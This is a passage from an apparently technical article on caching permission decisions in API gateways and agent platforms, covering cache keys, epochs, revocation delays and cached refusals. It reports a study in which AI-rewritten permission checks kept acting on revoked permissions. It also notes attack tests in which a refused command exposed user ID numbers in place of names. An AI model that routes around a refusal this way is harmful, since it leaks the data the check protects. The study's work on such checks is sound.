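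A cache key made from the token alone identifies the caller, unlike LiteLLM's truncated key, but it omits the action. AWS gives the example of an API with two routes, `/list-users` and `/list-admins`. If a caller is allowed to use only `/list-users`, the gateway can cache "allow" under the caller's token and then reuse it for `/list-admins`. Adding the route to the key makes the gateway cache a separate decision for each route.

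The token alone can be enough as the cache key if the stored result is a complete policy instead of a yes or no. The gateway then compares each new request with the stored list of what the caller may do, so one entry can correctly allow `/list-users` and refuse `/list-admins`.

### The Casbin failure

A cache can include a version check and still make the wrong comparison. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permissions before they act. The models had to make the checks fewer and less costly without breaking any rule. In one set of tests, the programs used Casbin, a real policy engine.

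A program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 stored each permission decision with an epoch and a version number. Before reusing a decision, it made two comparisons:

1. It compared the decision's epoch with another epoch in its own cache.
2. It asked the service for the current version number of that user in that domain, and compared it with the stored one.

Suppose both stored epochs are 4, and an administrator then removes a permission from a role. The service moves to epoch 5, but the program doesn't fetch the new value, so it compares 4 with 4. The second check uses a live value, the user's own version number, but changing a role doesn't change that number. Both checks pass, and the program acts on the removed permission.

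The program had passed all its tests because the early tests never changed a role. After the researchers added a role change, a correct version was available by the ninth round of rewriting. But the selection process ranked programs by stored scores, and the faulty program's score from the old tests was higher, so it stayed in first place until the experiment ended at round 40. Like the program, the selection process relied on a stored result after the conditions behind it had changed.

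Of 24 such experiments, 12 ended with an unsafe program when Zhang and colleagues ranked the programs by old scores. When they ranked the same programs by new tests, all 24 ended with a correct one. The correct programs' checks and actions also cost a median of 25.8% less than those of a program that checked permission once per request. In these tests, a program could therefore cache permissions and still behave correctly, but only if the cache detected role changes.

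A program in another experiment kept a separate stored decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission change, it rechecked request A and updated the shared number. The old decision for request B then looked current, although the program hadn't rechecked it. Each stored decision has to include the version number that was current when the program made it.

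An epoch can also change too often. In a test with a simulated user, a program needed consent for four actions, and the user withdrew consent after the second. The faulty version asked once and carried out all four. The repaired version compared the saved epoch with the current one and correctly refused the last two. But every action advanced the epoch, so the repaired version had to ask again each time. The cost rose from 16 units to 50, and the cache no longer produced any savings. Acme would have the same problem if every refund advanced the counter that marks changes in authority.

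### Should a system ever cache "allow"?

Caching "allow" is hardest to justify when an administrator has to stop something quickly. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent and makes it send a $73 refund every ten seconds. If the platform reuses "allow" for five minutes after Acme revokes the agent's authority, 30 more refunds go out, worth $2,190. A fresh 20-millisecond check for each of those refunds would have added only 0.6 seconds in total. With API Gateway's maximum cache time of one hour, 360 refunds go out, worth $26,280.

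Checks based on fixed rules are often faster than that. On one workstation, Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds for a complete decision, including writing the record, and 95% of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds. Caching such a decision saves very little time. A cache that relies only on a time limit also does not provide complete mediation, which requires a system to update cached results whenever authority changes.

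One argument for a short cache is that it reduces the load on the permission service. Snyk's security scanner has a rule, *API Gateway authorizer caching TTL is not configured*, that treats a disabled cache as a fault. The reasons given are slower responses, higher costs and a greater chance that the authoriser hits its rate limit and makes the whole service less available. A cached "allow" can also keep a service running through a brief outage. Revocation is rarely instant even without a decision cache, since large permission systems need time to update all their copies.

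An administrator can shorten the delay by clearing the cache after a revocation. AWS's *AuthorizersCache* describes a command that does this, but the command works only for one of the gateway's API types. It also deletes every caller's entries at once, so the authoriser has to handle each caller's next request.

| Choice | What it costs | How long a revoked permission can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
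| Check every action | A check each time, and no actions while the permission service is down | The gap between the check and the action |
| Cache "allow" with a live epoch | An epoch lookup each time, and work to make every relevant change advance it | Until the epoch advances |
| Cache "allow" for five minutes | Almost nothing on a hit | Five minutes |
| Cache "allow" for one run | Almost nothing on a hit | Until the run ends |
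| Reuse a person's approval after the three tests | A ledger, a credential check and few exact matches | Until the credential check can detect the change |

Whether to cache a decision, and for how long, depends on the action and on who makes the decision. For Acme's refunds, the platform should check every time, because a check takes milliseconds and a payment is hard to recover. For reading an ordinary order, it may be acceptable for a cached permission to last a minute or so after Mara loses access, since she could have read the same order just before. A coding agent that needs a model's judgement for every file access can't work without a cache, so the practical approach is to limit each cached decision to one run and a narrow set of folders.

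### Caching "deny"

Reusing an old refusal can block work that is now permitted, though it doesn't send money to anyone. If Acme gives Cole a new permission at 2:00 and he tries to use it at 2:01, a "deny" from 1:59 may still stop him. Kubernetes' shorter default cache time for "deny" limits this delay to 30 seconds. The cause can be hard to see from outside. In the forum thread *Api gateway custom authorizer caching problems*, a developer deliberately returned one refusal as a test and found that every later request failed too, without the authoriser running. One reply suggested caching a policy that covers all of the user's access or, preferably, turning the cache off.

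An outdated "deny" lets damage continue if it blocks an action that would freeze a stolen account or cancel a mistaken payment. A platform should avoid storing a "deny" that it returned only because the permission service failed to answer. Otherwise, a two-second fault could block people for as long as the cache entry lasts.

Many programs keep working after an occasional wrong refusal. Without an attack, 3.42% of the tool calls that *AgentBouncer* supervised had at least one wrong refusal, but only 0.25% failed as a result. In the attack tests, a common case was a command that tried to look up users' names and, when refused, showed their ID numbers instead.

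A person's refusal is also worth caching. If Mara rejects a refund and the platform doesn't store her decision, the agent can keep proposing the refund until she or Priya approves it by mistake. The platform can keep the rejection until something relevant changes, such as the arrival of the returned jacket, and then request approval again.

Developers may also respond to wrong refusals by granting too much access. When an authoriser returns a policy that covers only the first address a caller requests, API Gateway stores the policy and refuses the caller's requests to other addresses until it expires. AWS's *Why is my API Gateway proxy resource with a Lambda authorizer* fixes this with a policy that covers every address and method. In the sample code, any caller who passes the token check can use the whole API. A reader asked below the article why the gateway doesn't call the authoriser again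 when the stored policy doesn't cover an address. The gateway would then treat the request as an ordinary cache miss instead of wrongly refusing it, but would have to make one more call.
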